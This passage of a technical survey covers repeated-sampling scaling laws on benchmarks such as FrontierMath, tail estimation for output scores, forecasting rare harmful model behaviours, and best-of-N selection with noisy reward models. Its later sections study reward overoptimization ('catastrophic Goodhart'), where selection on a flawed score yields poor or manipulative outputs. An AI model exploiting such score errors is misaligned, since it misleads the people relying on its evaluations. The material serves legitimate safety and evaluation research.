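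Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that success rates cluster near zero in this way because benchmark designers aim for a spread of difficulty and because researchers take more interest in results that show neat power laws. Neither reason guarantees that other benchmarks will show the same pattern. The exponent b describes one model on one collection of problems, and removing the hardest tenth of them would change it.

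### Estimating the exponent

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their account on Brown's data for the Pythia models and the 128 MATH problems. The curve for each problem fell exponentially, while the average across problems followed a power law. The exponential curves were close to guaranteed. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the standard estimates for one problem at every k all follow from its count of successes, so the curve has almost no freedom to take another shape.

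The distribution of success rates is better evidence. The rates clustered near zero in roughly the expected way, and a three-parameter family of distributions fitted them well. The third parameter, a maximum for the success rate p, was needed because most of the models solved no problem reliably. This maximum was often as low as 0.1 or 0.01.

The theorems also suggest a way to estimate b with less computation. The usual method plots −log(pass@k) against k on logarithmic axes and fits a straight line. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit a distribution to the success rates and derive b from its shape near zero. With n samples per problem, they can't measure a success rate p between 0 and 1/n, but they know how many problems had no successes, so they choose a distribution that places about that many problems in this range. On synthetic data with a known exponent, the new method had about a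 tenth of the usual method's relative error and matched its accuracy with two to four orders of magnitude less computation. On the full Pythia data the two methods gave similar exponents, but the reduction in computation was measured on the synthetic data.

Kazdan and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Schaeffer's, later found faults in both methods. The points on the straight-line chart all come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated, and the fitted line often predicts coverage above 100%. The newer estimator sorts success rates into bins in a way that exaggerates the number of very hard problems, so it underestimates coverage at large k. Their replacement fits a beta distribution, from a flexible family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1, directly to the counts of successes, and takes more samples from the problems that look hardest. Using 10,000 samples in total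 for a whole benchmark, its forecasts were closer than those of either older method to the coverage measured with 10,000 samples per problem. This comparison can't test forecasts about problems with p below about one in 10,000, because the data contain no information on them.

### Two other models of the same curve

In *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, Levi (2024) had already fitted Brown's curves with two models. In the first, the problems' difficulties follow a beta distribution, with a typical exponent of about 0.35, and a constant factor caps coverage below 100%. In the second, all problems are equally hard but the attempts are correlated, so the i-th attempt is worth only i^(−κ) of an independent one. With κ = 1, ten thousand correlated attempts would be worth fewer than ten independent attempts.

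Both models match the data well, so telling which is right requires results on individual problems as well as the coverage curve. Brown and colleagues drew their samples independently, and success rates on single problems ranged from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. Bay and Yearick tested for correlation directly in another dataset, in which a small Llama model attempted 500 problems in five separate sessions. Success rates barely varied between sessions beyond ordinary sampling noise (the estimated correlation was 0.0007). Varied difficulty is the better explanation, and Levi presents the correlated version only as an effective description.

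### Repeated runs on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of original and very hard mathematics problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. The answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so lucky guesses are rare. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) has the fullest public record of repeated attempts at these problems. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times on each of 290 problems, and OpenAI ran ChatGPT Agent, which could also search the web, 16 times. The table shows coverage and the percentage points gained with each doubling of attempts.

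| Attempts | GPT-5 | Gain | ChatGPT Agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | | 27% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 | 34% | 6.9 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 | 40% | 5.9 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 | 45% | 4.8 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 | 49% | 4.0 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 | | |

Both curves grow more slowly than the logarithm of the number of attempts, which would rise by the same amount with each doubling. GPT-5's curve doesn't follow the power law −log(pass@k) ≈ a·k^(−b) either, because the value of b implied by successive rows falls steadily, from 0.22 for the first doubling to 0.06 for the last. Many of the remaining problems must have p far below 1/32, or equal to zero.

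Epoch AI noticed that each doubling of the number of attempts gained about one percentage point less than the previous one, and concluded that GPT-5's solve rate would probably level off below 50%. Assuming a slower decline, in which each gain is 70% of the one before, gives a similar limit. As a check, Epoch AI gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and all 1,000 attempts failed.

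Across all the runs Epoch AI had on file, models solved 165 of the 290 problems (57%) at least once. Different models mostly solved the same problems. GPT-5 solved only one problem in 32 runs that no other model had solved, while ChatGPT Agent, helped by web search, solved 14. Epoch AI guessed that all these models together would solve less than 70% of the problems even with unlimited runs. This guess allowed for errors in up to 10% of the problems.

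That allowance was much too small. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A model that solves a problem correctly has almost no chance of matching a wrong answer key, so faulty problems look like impossible ones, as the occasional GSM8K problem did in 2024. Some of the 125 unsolved problems were probably faulty, so part of the plateau came from errors in the benchmark rather than from GPT-5's limits. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported higher scores across the board on the corrected version, with Claude Fable 5 reaching 87% on the part of the benchmark that the 2025 runs had covered. These scores do not refute the 70% guess, which concerned older models and the old answer key, but they show that such a ceiling can quickly become outdated.

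A new model has its own distribution of p, and its p need not be higher on every problem. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) notes that training which raises pass@1 often lowers pass@k.

More recent tests on research mathematics mostly include too few attempts to show how the success rate changes with the number of attempts. First Proof (2026) tested AI systems on ten research problems in October, and each was solved by at least one system. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven for $36, and ProofCouncil, a system that organises many calls to the same model, solved nine for $1,888. Reducing the failures from three to one therefore cost about 50 times as much, though ProofCouncil does more than repeat independent attempts.

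Open problems are harder still. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models $300 per problem to settle 68 open conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, and the other four scored zero. Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the list and the budget because announcements of AI solutions to famous problems rarely disclose how many attempts failed, or how many other problems were tried without success. Without those numbers, readers can tell from a success that p is above zero but can't estimate its value.

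### No chance or a very small one

Bay and Yearick show that if a model has no chance of solving a share π₀ of the problems, coverage approaches 1 − π₀ but never exceeds it. A plateau in the data is not enough to determine π₀, because problems with p = 0 and problems with p = one in a million produce the same flat curve over a few thousand attempts. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore treats a plateau as evidence of saturation, not as a direct estimate of π₀.

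Failures can only put an upper limit on p. After n attempts that all fail, the limit at 95% confidence is about 3/n. Epoch AI's 100 extra attempts therefore limit p to about 3% on each of the ten problems. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026), which studies language models with parts of their networks removed, used a standard budget of 2,048 responses per mathematics problem. If all of them fail, the limit drops to about 0.15%, but the paper still warns that unobserved successes may be rare rather than impossible.

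A language model gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability, so p is seldom exactly zero, and Brown and colleagues point out that unlimited samples would give perfect coverage. Common sampling settings remove this guarantee. The pruning study let its models choose only among the 20 likeliest tokens at each step and cut every response off at 8,192 tokens, so a solution that needed a token outside those 20 or a longer response had zero chance. In practice, though, a p of 10^(−1000) is no more useful than zero. For a user with a budget of k attempts, the important quantity is the share of problems with p below about 1/k, and k attempts per problem are enough to estimate it.

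Partial progress can sometimes show that p is above zero before any attempt succeeds. Epoch AI gives the example of a solution with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The chance of getting all ten right in one attempt is then 1 in 1,024, and it takes 709 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success. If someone can grade the steps separately, a few dozen failed attempts might show that the model can do each one. Naskręcki's problem had seven such steps, and the eleven attempts together covered most of the solution, although only one reached the right answer.

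## Measuring a tail and extrapolating from it

When outputs have numerical quality scores, forecasters can use the growth laws to predict the best score among N outputs from the tail of the score distribution for a single output. They have to estimate that tail from data, usually with far fewer samples than the forecast covers, so small errors in the tail index ξ become large errors in the forecast.

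### Excesses over a threshold

Choose a high threshold u, such as the level that 5% of samples exceed, and record how far each of those samples lies above it. These amounts are the *excesses*. For a Pareto tail, the chance that a sample already above u is also above u + y is

((u + y)/u)^(−α) = (1 + y/u)^(−α).

For an exponential distribution with mean 1, the same chance is e^(−y), whatever the threshold. The *Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem* generalises these two cases. If the maximum of a distribution has one of the three classical limits, then its excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow a *generalised Pareto distribution*:

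Pr(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

with e^(−y/σ) taking over at ξ = 0. Here ξ is the tail index and σ sets the scale. A negative ξ puts a ceiling on the excesses at σ/|ξ|.

The usual way to fit this distribution is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the ξ and σ that make the observed excesses most probable. If a share q of samples exceeds u, the level that one sample in N exceeds is then

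u + (σ/ξ)·((Nq)^ξ − 1), or u + σ ln(Nq) when ξ = 0.

Suppose q is 5%. For N = 1,000, this level lies 3.2σ above the threshold if ξ = −0.1, 3.9σ if ξ = 0 and 4.8σ if ξ = 0.1. For N = 10⁶, the distances are 6.6σ, 10.8σ and 19.5σ.

Estimating ξ to within 0.1 takes a lot of data. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, plans sample sizes with a classical formula for the standard error of the maximum-likelihood estimate, (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of excesses. If the threshold keeps the top 5% of 2,000 samples, there are 100 excesses, and the standard error is about 0.1 when ξ is near zero. Moving ξ by one standard error in either direction gives forecasts for a million samples that range from 6.6σ to 19.5σ.

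The other 1,900 samples barely help, because two distributions can be identical over their lowest 95% and have completely different tails. Lowering the threshold yields more excesses, but the theorem holds only for high thresholds, so the extra data may bias the estimate.

Normal samples have this bias even at a high threshold. Their limiting index ξ is zero, but a generalised Pareto fit to everything above the 99% quantile gives about −0.1, which implies a ceiling a little over six standard deviations above the mean, although the normal distribution has no ceiling. The fit still puts the one-in-a-million level at 4.6 standard deviations, close to the true 4.75, whereas fixing ξ at zero gives 5.4. A fitted index describes the tail over a certain range and may differ from the limiting index.

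### The Hill estimator

For tails that follow a power law there is a simpler method. The logarithm of a Pareto variable has an exponential tail with mean ξ, so averaging logarithms gives an estimate. Sort the samples from largest to smallest, X₁ ≥ X₂ ≥ …, and take the k largest. The *Hill estimator* is

ξ̂ = (1/k) · [ln(X₁/X_(k+1)) + … + ln(X_k/X_(k+1))].

*Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions* (Ahn, Juneja and colleagues, 2025) gives the estimate's variance as roughly ξ²/k and a bound on its bias that grows with k. With ten samples in the average (k = 10), the standard error is about a third of ξ. Analysts usually plot the estimate against k and look for a stretch where it is flat.

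No term in the average can be negative, so the Hill estimator gives a positive index even for a light tail. On a large standard normal sample, it gives about 0.21 for the top 5%, 0.13 for the top 1% and 0.08 for the top 0.1%. This steady decline indicates that there is no power law. The estimate also changes if you add a constant to every sample, which is awkward for reward models because the zero of their scores is usually arbitrary.

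### Fitting compared with counting

The alternative to fitting a tail is to draw enough samples to count the rare outputs directly. Estimating a probability p to within 10%, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 480/p samples by Ahn and colleagues' figures, or 480 million for a one-in-a-million output.

Estimating a tail probability p takes far fewer samples if the data are known to be normal, exponential or Pareto, because the required sample then grows only as the square of log(1/p). The generalised Pareto fit assumes less and needs far more data. In experiments with heavy-tailed data, for probabilities of around one in a million or higher, it needed more samples than simply counting how often the event occurred, even when the data followed a generalised Pareto distribution. When the data came from a slightly different heavy-tailed distribution, the estimate of a one-in-a-million probability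 was still off by more than 10% after over a billion samples.

Choosing the wrong family of distributions can be even worse. For a dataset with mean 10 and variance 2, the chance of exceeding 16.3 is about 4 in a million under a normal fit and about a thousand times higher under a generalised Pareto fit.

A best-of-N forecast can still be useful when the estimated tail probability is off by much more than 10%. Overestimating that probability by a factor of two changes the forecast about as much as doubling N, which is a small change if the tail is light. For light tails, fitting is therefore more useful for forecasting the best of N than these results suggest. A thousandfold error would ruin the forecast whether the tail is light or heavy.

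### Reward-model scores

Most measurements of tails in AI outputs use scores from reward models, because they are easy to collect in large numbers. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso made some of the earliest in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). They wanted to know whether reward models' errors are heavy-tailed, because they had proved that such errors can defeat a common safeguard in training. They had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 short responses and scored them with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha. The scores looked roughly normal, with a longer tail on the low side, and the Hill plot never leveled off.

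Kwa and colleagues also scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores for these had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, and the Hill estimate was about 0.20 for part of its range. That is weak evidence for a power law, since the top few percent of a normal sample can give a similar value. They considered the result ambiguous and gave more weight to the responses from Llama, which are closer to what a reward model scores in use.

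Li, Qian and Mou (2026) studied the upper tail of reward scores in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*. They had a small, one-billion-parameter Llama model complete partial solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and scored the results with a newer reward model. They collected 5,000 scores for each of two partial solutions. A normal curve fitted to all the scores fit the extremes poorly, but one fitted to the top 20% matched them closely, with R² values of 0.996 and 0.999. In nine further examples, the distributions had irregular bodies, some with several peaks, but their upper tails also looked normal.

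All eleven examples come from one generator and one competition. Five thousand scores also show the tail only to about the one-in-5,000 level, so the fits can't rule out a heavier tail beyond that.

Li and colleagues use the normal tail to predict the best of N from m samples, where m is much smaller than N. They assume that the top share α of scores follows a normal curve exactly and place no restriction on the rest. To stay clear of the boundary, they fit only the top α/2. With their choice of α = 0.2, the procedure is:

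1. Draw m responses, score them, and keep the top 10% of the scores.
2. Compute the mean and the standard deviation s of the scores kept.
3. Find the normal distribution whose own top tenth has this mean and standard deviation. Its standard deviation is σ̂ = 2.43s, and its mean μ̂ is the mean from step 2 minus 1.755σ̂.
4. Predict that the best of N will score μ̂ + σ̂e_N, the expected maximum for that normal distribution.

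They prove that, once m is large enough, the prediction error is with probability at least 1 − δ no more than

c · [√(log N · log(1/δ)/m) + (1 − α/2)^N],

where c depends on the distribution and on α. The second term comes from the chance that none of the N samples lands in the fitted part of the tail, and it is negligible by N = 100. The first term grows very slowly with N. Moving the forecast from the best of a thousand to the best of a million doubles log N, so doubling m is enough to keep the bound where it was.

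The bound depends on the tail being exactly normal, and c can be large. With m = 100, the fit uses only ten scores. If the tail is normal, a forecast for N = 1,000 then has a standard error of about 0.6σ, which is nearly as large as the 0.73σ by which the expected maximum rises between N = 100 and N = 1,000. With m = 5,000, the standard error is about 0.16σ even for a forecast of the best of a million.

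Li and colleagues tested a search method that uses the predictions to decide which partial solutions get more samples. They did not compare the predicted best of N with the observed one. In most of their runs m was between 20 and 65, so each fit used between two and seven scores. That may be enough to choose between candidates, but it is too few for an accurate forecast.

Yano and colleagues fitted extreme-value distributions to reward scores for Pythia-12B's answers to MATH problems, and judged the fits reasonable. But they fitted whole distributions, and such fits depend far more on the body of the distribution than on its upper tail.

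Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give indirect support for normal tails in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They trained small reward models on M comparisons between pairs of responses, used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses, and measured the quality of the chosen response with a much larger reward model. In their theory, M comparisons can rank about √(2M) responses, so the best achievable gain grows in proportion to √(log M) if quality is normally distributed and to log M if it is exponentially distributed. For their smallest reward model, with M running from 600 to 300,000, the normal curve explained 99.2% of the variance and the exponential curve 99.0%, which was not a statistically significant difference. With two larger reward models, tests favoured the normal curve. Fitting a growth curve is a poor substitute for measuring the tail, because the two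 curves barely differ even over a five-hundredfold range of M.

### Three false positives

Zhou asked whether the tail index could reveal a difference between language models that averages miss. Four open models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, each completed 30,000 prompts once, and the Detoxify classifier estimated the probability that each completion was toxic. The resulting tail describes scores across prompts. Best-of-N depends instead on the tail of repeated samples from one prompt, but the estimation problems are the same.

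Zhou fixed the rules before the main runs. Two models can be compared only if they have nearly the same mean and nearly the same average over their worst tenth. Each must also have at least 500 excesses and pass a goodness-of-fit test for the generalised Pareto distribution. Its estimated index must change by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves by two percentage points. The models then count as different only if the 95% confidence intervals for their indices don't overlap and the estimates differ by more than 0.1.

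An ordinary statistical test needs about 15.7/Δ² excesses from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ between two indices near zero. This comes to 390 excesses for a difference of 0.2, 1,570 for 0.1 and 6,280 for 0.05. With a 5% threshold, getting 1,570 excesses takes 31,400 samples per model. Zhou's rules are stricter than the ordinary test, so these figures are minimums. In simulations with 1,570 excesses, Zhou's rules detected a true difference of 0.1 only 46% of the time and a difference of about 0.15 80% of the time.

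Zhou compared one model with a version of itself that had random noise added to its inputs. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, the two versions appeared to differ. Their estimated indices were 0.69 and 0.97, and both fits passed the goodness-of-fit test. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916. The pilot had only 100 excesses for each version, which makes the standard error of the difference about 0.26, so sampling error alone could easily have produced the pilot's difference of 0.28.

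The values near 0.9 were misleading too. Detoxify's probabilities can't exceed 1, so their true tail index can't be positive, yet at the 95% threshold all four models appeared to have very heavy tails. Three of the four failed the goodness-of-fit test. All four passed after Zhou replaced each probability s with its logit, ln(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit, and refitted at the 99% threshold.

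| Model | ξ from probabilities, 95% threshold | ξ from logits, 99% threshold (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | 0.00 (−0.13 to 0.11) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.98 | −0.06 (−0.23 to 0.05) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | −0.10 (−0.22 to −0.01) |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1.21 | −0.18 (−0.27 to −0.09) |

Zhou attributes the heavy-tailed readings to the upper limit, but the change of unit probably accounts for part of them. Most completions had probabilities well below 1%, and for a small probability s, the logit is almost equal to ln s. An exponential tail in the logits therefore looks like a power law in the probabilities, until the probabilities approach 1. Extrapolating that power law would soon predict probabilities above 1.

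The slightly negative values don't prove that the logits have a ceiling, since normal data would give about −0.1 at the same threshold.

The remaining false positive came from the choice of threshold. Zhou compared all six pairs of models at five thresholds from 95% to 99%. Only at the 97% threshold, one pair met every condition except stability, with a difference of 0.139 and intervals that did not overlap. A researcher who reported only that threshold would have had a publishable result, but the estimate for Qwen, one of the two models, varied with a standard deviation of 0.17 as the threshold changed.

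Zhou concluded that no pair showed a real difference. Only one pair had averages close enough to qualify for comparison, and its indices differed by 0.095, with overlapping intervals. Zhou takes this to mean that the test found no large difference, not that none exists. The test was also weaker than planned. Zhou chose the 99% threshold after seeing the data, and at that level 30,000 prompts leave only about 300 excesses, below the protocol's minimum of 500.

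### Forecasting rare behaviours

A forecast is most convincing when someone later draws the larger sample and checks, as Jones, Tong and colleagues did in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). The first author is Erik Jones of Anthropic, not the economist. A developer may test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to answer millions. The team aimed to use the small test to predict how likely the worst query in the larger set is to produce an undesired response, such as harmful information.

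The researchers used the model's token probabilities to compute the exact chance p that each query would produce a particular bad response. This gives a number for every query, even if p is one in a billion. Counting bad responses would not work, because a small test may contain none.

They convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which has no upper limit, and assume that the distribution of scores has a Gumbel limit and a roughly exponential tail. In the tail, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is then roughly linear in ψ. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores.

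This means that −ln p for the worst of n queries falls as a power of n. Suppose the worst query in a hundred has p = 10^(−6) and the worst in a thousand has p = 10^(−4). Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies −ln p by two-thirds. The forecast for p is about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, for two Claude models and their base versions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. A minority of very bad forecasts raised the average. Since 72% of the errors were below one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have averaged at least 3.5.

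Using only the ten highest scores also made underestimates less common. The Gumbel method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method, and underestimates are the more dangerous mistake in safety testing. The gap between the methods was wider in forecasts of how often queries would pass a fixed level of p that no query in the test had reached. The Gumbel forecasts were off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude on average, and the simpler method's by 3.3 to 4.0.

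Accuracy varied considerably with the task. A smaller experiment estimated p by sampling responses repeatedly and checking them for key information, which is closer to real use. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. For multiple-choice questions about whether a model would take actions such as seeking power, it was 0.06. These probabilities were often already substantial, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale.

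The forecasts also helped to decide whether a cheap model or a better one that cost 10 to 100 times as much should write the test queries. Following the forecasts led to the right choice 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts led to the right choice 79% of the time.

All these tests extrapolate by at most three orders of magnitude and draw the test queries and the later queries from the same source. A slope based on ten points is also uncertain by roughly a third, and that uncertainty matters more the further one extrapolates.

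### Speedups and other real outcomes

Reward scores, toxicity ratings and token probabilities all come from models, but for best-of-N, the tails of real results, such as the speed of a program, are more important. A limited search found no published fit to the tail of such results, though some may exist. The few tabulated results give only hints.

*EvoEngineer* (2025) compares methods for writing faster kernels with language models, and counts how many kernels fall into each range of speedup. With Claude Sonnet 4 and one of the methods, the best of three runs was less than twice as fast as the original on 67 of 89 kernels. It was two to five times as fast on 17, five to ten times as fast on one, and more than ten times as fast on four. The tail looks heavy, but four kernels are too few to estimate its index. The counts also mix different kernels, some of which may have had slow originals,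 so they don't give the distribution of repeated attempts at a single kernel.

*LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency* (2026) reports 240 runs, several on each problem, in which a language model rewrote formal descriptions of combinatorial problems so that a solver would finish sooner. In 144 runs, the rewritten version ran faster on new instances. In 67, the search returned the original, and in 29 it returned a version that had looked faster in validation but did not improve on the new instances. On two of the problems, most runs gained little or nothing while a few found large improvements. With one search strategy, the median speedup over 24 runs was 1.01 but the geometric mean was 1.69, so the distribution was lopsided even on a logarithmic scale. But each strategy had only three runs per problem, far too few to show the shape of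 a tail.

Measuring such a tail properly would take thousands of independent attempts at the same task, each measured reliably. By Zhou's formula, distinguishing an index of 0 from one of 0.2 takes about 390 excesses per task, or nearly 8,000 working programs at a 5% threshold. In the kernel experiment, Gemini made only 100 attempts per task.

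## Selecting with a noisy score

Knowing the exact tail of the quality distribution is enough to predict the quality of the selected output only if the selector can tell which of the N outputs is best. Most selectors rank outputs by a score that contains some error. Let Q be an output's quality, S its score and Z the error, so that S = Q + Z.

### When quality and error are normal

Suppose that Q and S are jointly normal, so that a scatter plot of many outputs forms an elliptical cloud. Let ρ be their correlation and σ the standard deviation of Q. The average quality of outputs with a given score then follows a straight line: outputs that score z standard deviations above the mean are on average ρσz better than the mean. The selector sees only the scores, so the same line applies to the output it keeps. That output scores on average e_N standard deviations above the mean, which gives

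expected gain in quality = ρ·σ·e_N.

With ρ = 0.5, the top-scoring of 10,000 samples is on average 1.93σ above the mean, compared with 3.85σ for a perfect selector. A perfect selector needs only 23 samples to gain 1.93σ, and the noisy selector needs nearly 600 to match a perfect selector with ten. In about one of every 70 selections from 10,000 samples, the noisy selector picks a sample that is worse than the mean.

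In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive an equivalent result for independent errors. On average, a fraction Var(Q)/(Var(Q) + Var(Z)) of any excess in the score is quality, and the rest is error. This fraction equals ρ², so at ρ = 0.5 it is a quarter. The best of 10,000 then scores 7.7σ above the mean, of which 1.93σ is quality and 5.8σ is error. They call this shortfall "regressional Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it.

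The formula still holds if the error is correlated with quality, provided that the two are jointly normal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) work out this case in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* and find that expected quality keeps growing in proportion to the score threshold. So under joint normality, a score that helps choose between two outputs also helps choose among a million.

Testing a selector only on its finalists, the outputs it scored highest, can make it look less useful than it is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that the correlation between score and quality among the finalists falls towards zero as they become a smaller fraction of all outputs. This happens even with normal errors, though very slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi call the case with normal errors benign because the finalists as a group keep getting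 better.

### Heavy-tailed errors

With heavy-tailed errors, more samples can make the winner worse. Kwa and colleagues prove a theorem about outputs whose score exceeds a threshold t. It assumes that:

- Q and Z are independent, and Q has a finite mean;
- Z is *subexponential*, meaning that Pr(Z₁ + Z₂ > x)/Pr(Z > x) approaches 2 for two independent errors, so that a very large sum nearly always comes from one very large error;
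- Q has a sufficiently lighter tail than Z, meaning that t^p·Pr(Q > t)/Pr(Z > t) approaches zero for some p > 1.

Under the theorem's conditions, the average quality of outputs that score above a threshold t approaches the average quality of all outputs as t grows. Normally distributed quality with lognormal or Pareto errors meets these conditions. The theorem also applies to best-of-N because, given the second-highest score, the selected output is a random output that scores above it, and the second-highest score rises without limit as N grows.

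Comparing an output of average quality with one that is three points better shows why this happens. The better output can pass the threshold with an error three points smaller. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the threshold is six points above average quality, the better output is 1.4 million times as likely to pass. If the errors have a Pareto tail with α = 2 and the threshold is 100 points above average quality, it is only 6% more likely to pass. With the Pareto tail, this advantage approaches zero as the threshold rises, so selection stops favouring better outputs. The rest of the proof shows that high scores very rarely come from extreme quality, or from quality and error that are both moderately high.

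Kwa and colleagues call this result "catastrophic Goodhart". A reader of an earlier post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023), objected to the name because the winner is only as bad as a random sample. Thomas and Kwa replied that they had in mind "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model losing an old skill while learning a new one. As long as errors are independent of quality, selecting on the score cannot push expected quality below the average.

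Kwa and colleagues also prove a converse. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, the winner's expected quality grows without limit. Exponential errors mark the boundary between the two results. With normal quality and exponential errors of mean m, the expected gain rises towards σ²/m as N grows. If m = σ, ρ is about 0.71 and the gain never exceeds 1σ, however many samples one draws. Normal errors with the same ρ would give a gain of 1.09σ at N = 10 and 3.4σ at N = 10⁶. The correlation between score and quality, which most tests of a selector measure, therefore does not determine how much a large N will help.

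The theorem gives only the limit, so Kwa and colleagues ran simulations to test practical values of N. They drew up to 65,536 samples, with 100 trials at each size. The standard deviation of quality was twice that of the error, so the correlation between score and quality was 0.89. With normal errors, the winner's quality rose throughout this range. They also tried six combinations with heavy-tailed errors of the same standard deviation, either lognormal or from Student's t distribution. In five of them, the winner's quality peaked at around 100 to 1,000 samples and then declined. In the sixth, it peaked only near the end of the range. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite, selection never produced a significant gain.

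The decline after the peak can be slow. If the errors have a Pareto tail, the remaining gain is roughly ασ²/t once errors dominate the highest scores, and t grows as N^(1/α). With α = 3, reducing the gain tenfold takes a thousand times as many samples.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a much more cautious rule for errors with power-law tails, warning that selecting a fraction of outputs smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) may do harm. The limit is the top 49%, or the best of two, at a correlation of ρ = 0.9, and the top 14%, or the best of seven, at ρ = 0.99. In simulations by Kwa and colleagues at a similar correlation, more samples usually kept helping up to a hundred or more, so the rule is far too strict for those distributions.

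### Heavy-tailed quality

If quality has the heavier tail, Q and Z swap places in the theorem. Thomas and Kwa point out that the winner's expected error then returns to its average, and selecting for a high score selects almost entirely for quality.

Suppose that quality has a Pareto distribution with α = 2 that starts at 1, and errors in the score are normal with a standard deviation of 5. About 95% of outputs have a quality between 1 and 4.5, so the score is a poor measure of a typical output's quality. With ten samples, the selection usually depends more on error than on quality. With 10,000 samples, a perfect selector would find an output of quality 177 on average, and the noisy selector's average is less than one point lower. The best outputs are so far ahead of the rest that an error of 5 or 10 points seldom matters.

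This example assumes that errors stay the same size as quality grows. When a judge estimates the value of inventions or companies, the errors are more likely to grow in proportion to the value. The logarithm of the score is then the logarithm of quality plus the logarithm of the error, and the logarithm of a Pareto variable has only an exponential tail. If the logarithm of the error is normal with standard deviation τ, the winner's typical quality still grows as N^(1/α), but noise multiplies it by about e^(−ατ²/2). For α = 2 and τ = 0.5, this factor is 0.78.

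Percentage errors in the score reduce the quality of the selected output far more when quality is lognormal, because ρ multiplies the exponent. If the logarithm of quality has σ = 1, the typical output selected from a million has quality e^4.86, or about 129, under perfect selection, and e^2.43, or about 11, at ρ = 0.5.

### Errors that depend on quality

The heavy-tail results above all assume that error is independent of quality. Another reader of Thomas and Kwa's post found this implausible. An expert may normally judge research proposals well, but a proposal written to manipulate the expert could receive a very high rating for reasons unrelated to random noise.

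Kwa and colleagues show that the reassuring result for light-tailed errors can fail when the errors are not independent of quality. Let quality be standard normal. If every output's error is normal with variance 4, the winner's expected quality grows without limit as more outputs are sampled. If the selector instead makes these errors only on outputs with quality between −1 and 1, and scores all others exactly, it is strictly more accurate, but nearly every very high score belongs to a mediocre output with a lucky error. Among outputs scoring above 5, these mediocre outputs outnumber those with quality above 5 by more than 10,000 to one. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the winner's expected quality as 0. It should be 1, because with normal errors the highest scores in this range come mostly from outputs with quality near 1, but their conclusion that the gain stops growing is correct.

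Selection can also be harmful when the error depends on quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has the same mean and variance at every level of quality, but its tail is heaviest for the worst outputs. Selecting ever higher scores then drives expected quality to minus infinity. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, quality cannot fall below zero and low-quality outputs tend to have larger errors, so selection drives quality to zero. They find that this happens faster when the error has a lighter tail. That is true for a given score threshold, but a lighter tail also makes high thresholds harder to reach. As the number of samples N grows, the expected quality of the top-scoring output falls as about 2/N whatever the tail index.

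### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI ran the classic experiment on this problem in 2022. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of quality. They had it label pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then used the smaller models to select the best of N responses and measured how the gold model scored the responses they selected.

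They plotted the results against the *KL divergence*, which measures how far selection has moved the distribution of outputs. It is the average, over selected outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely selection has made them. The win rate u of a best-of-N winner has density N·u^(N−1), compared with 1 for a single sample. Averaging the logarithm of N·u^(N−1) over winners gives

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N,

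whatever the distribution of scores, as long as there are no ties. It is 1.4 at N = 10, 3.6 at N = 100 and 10.0 at N = 60,000.

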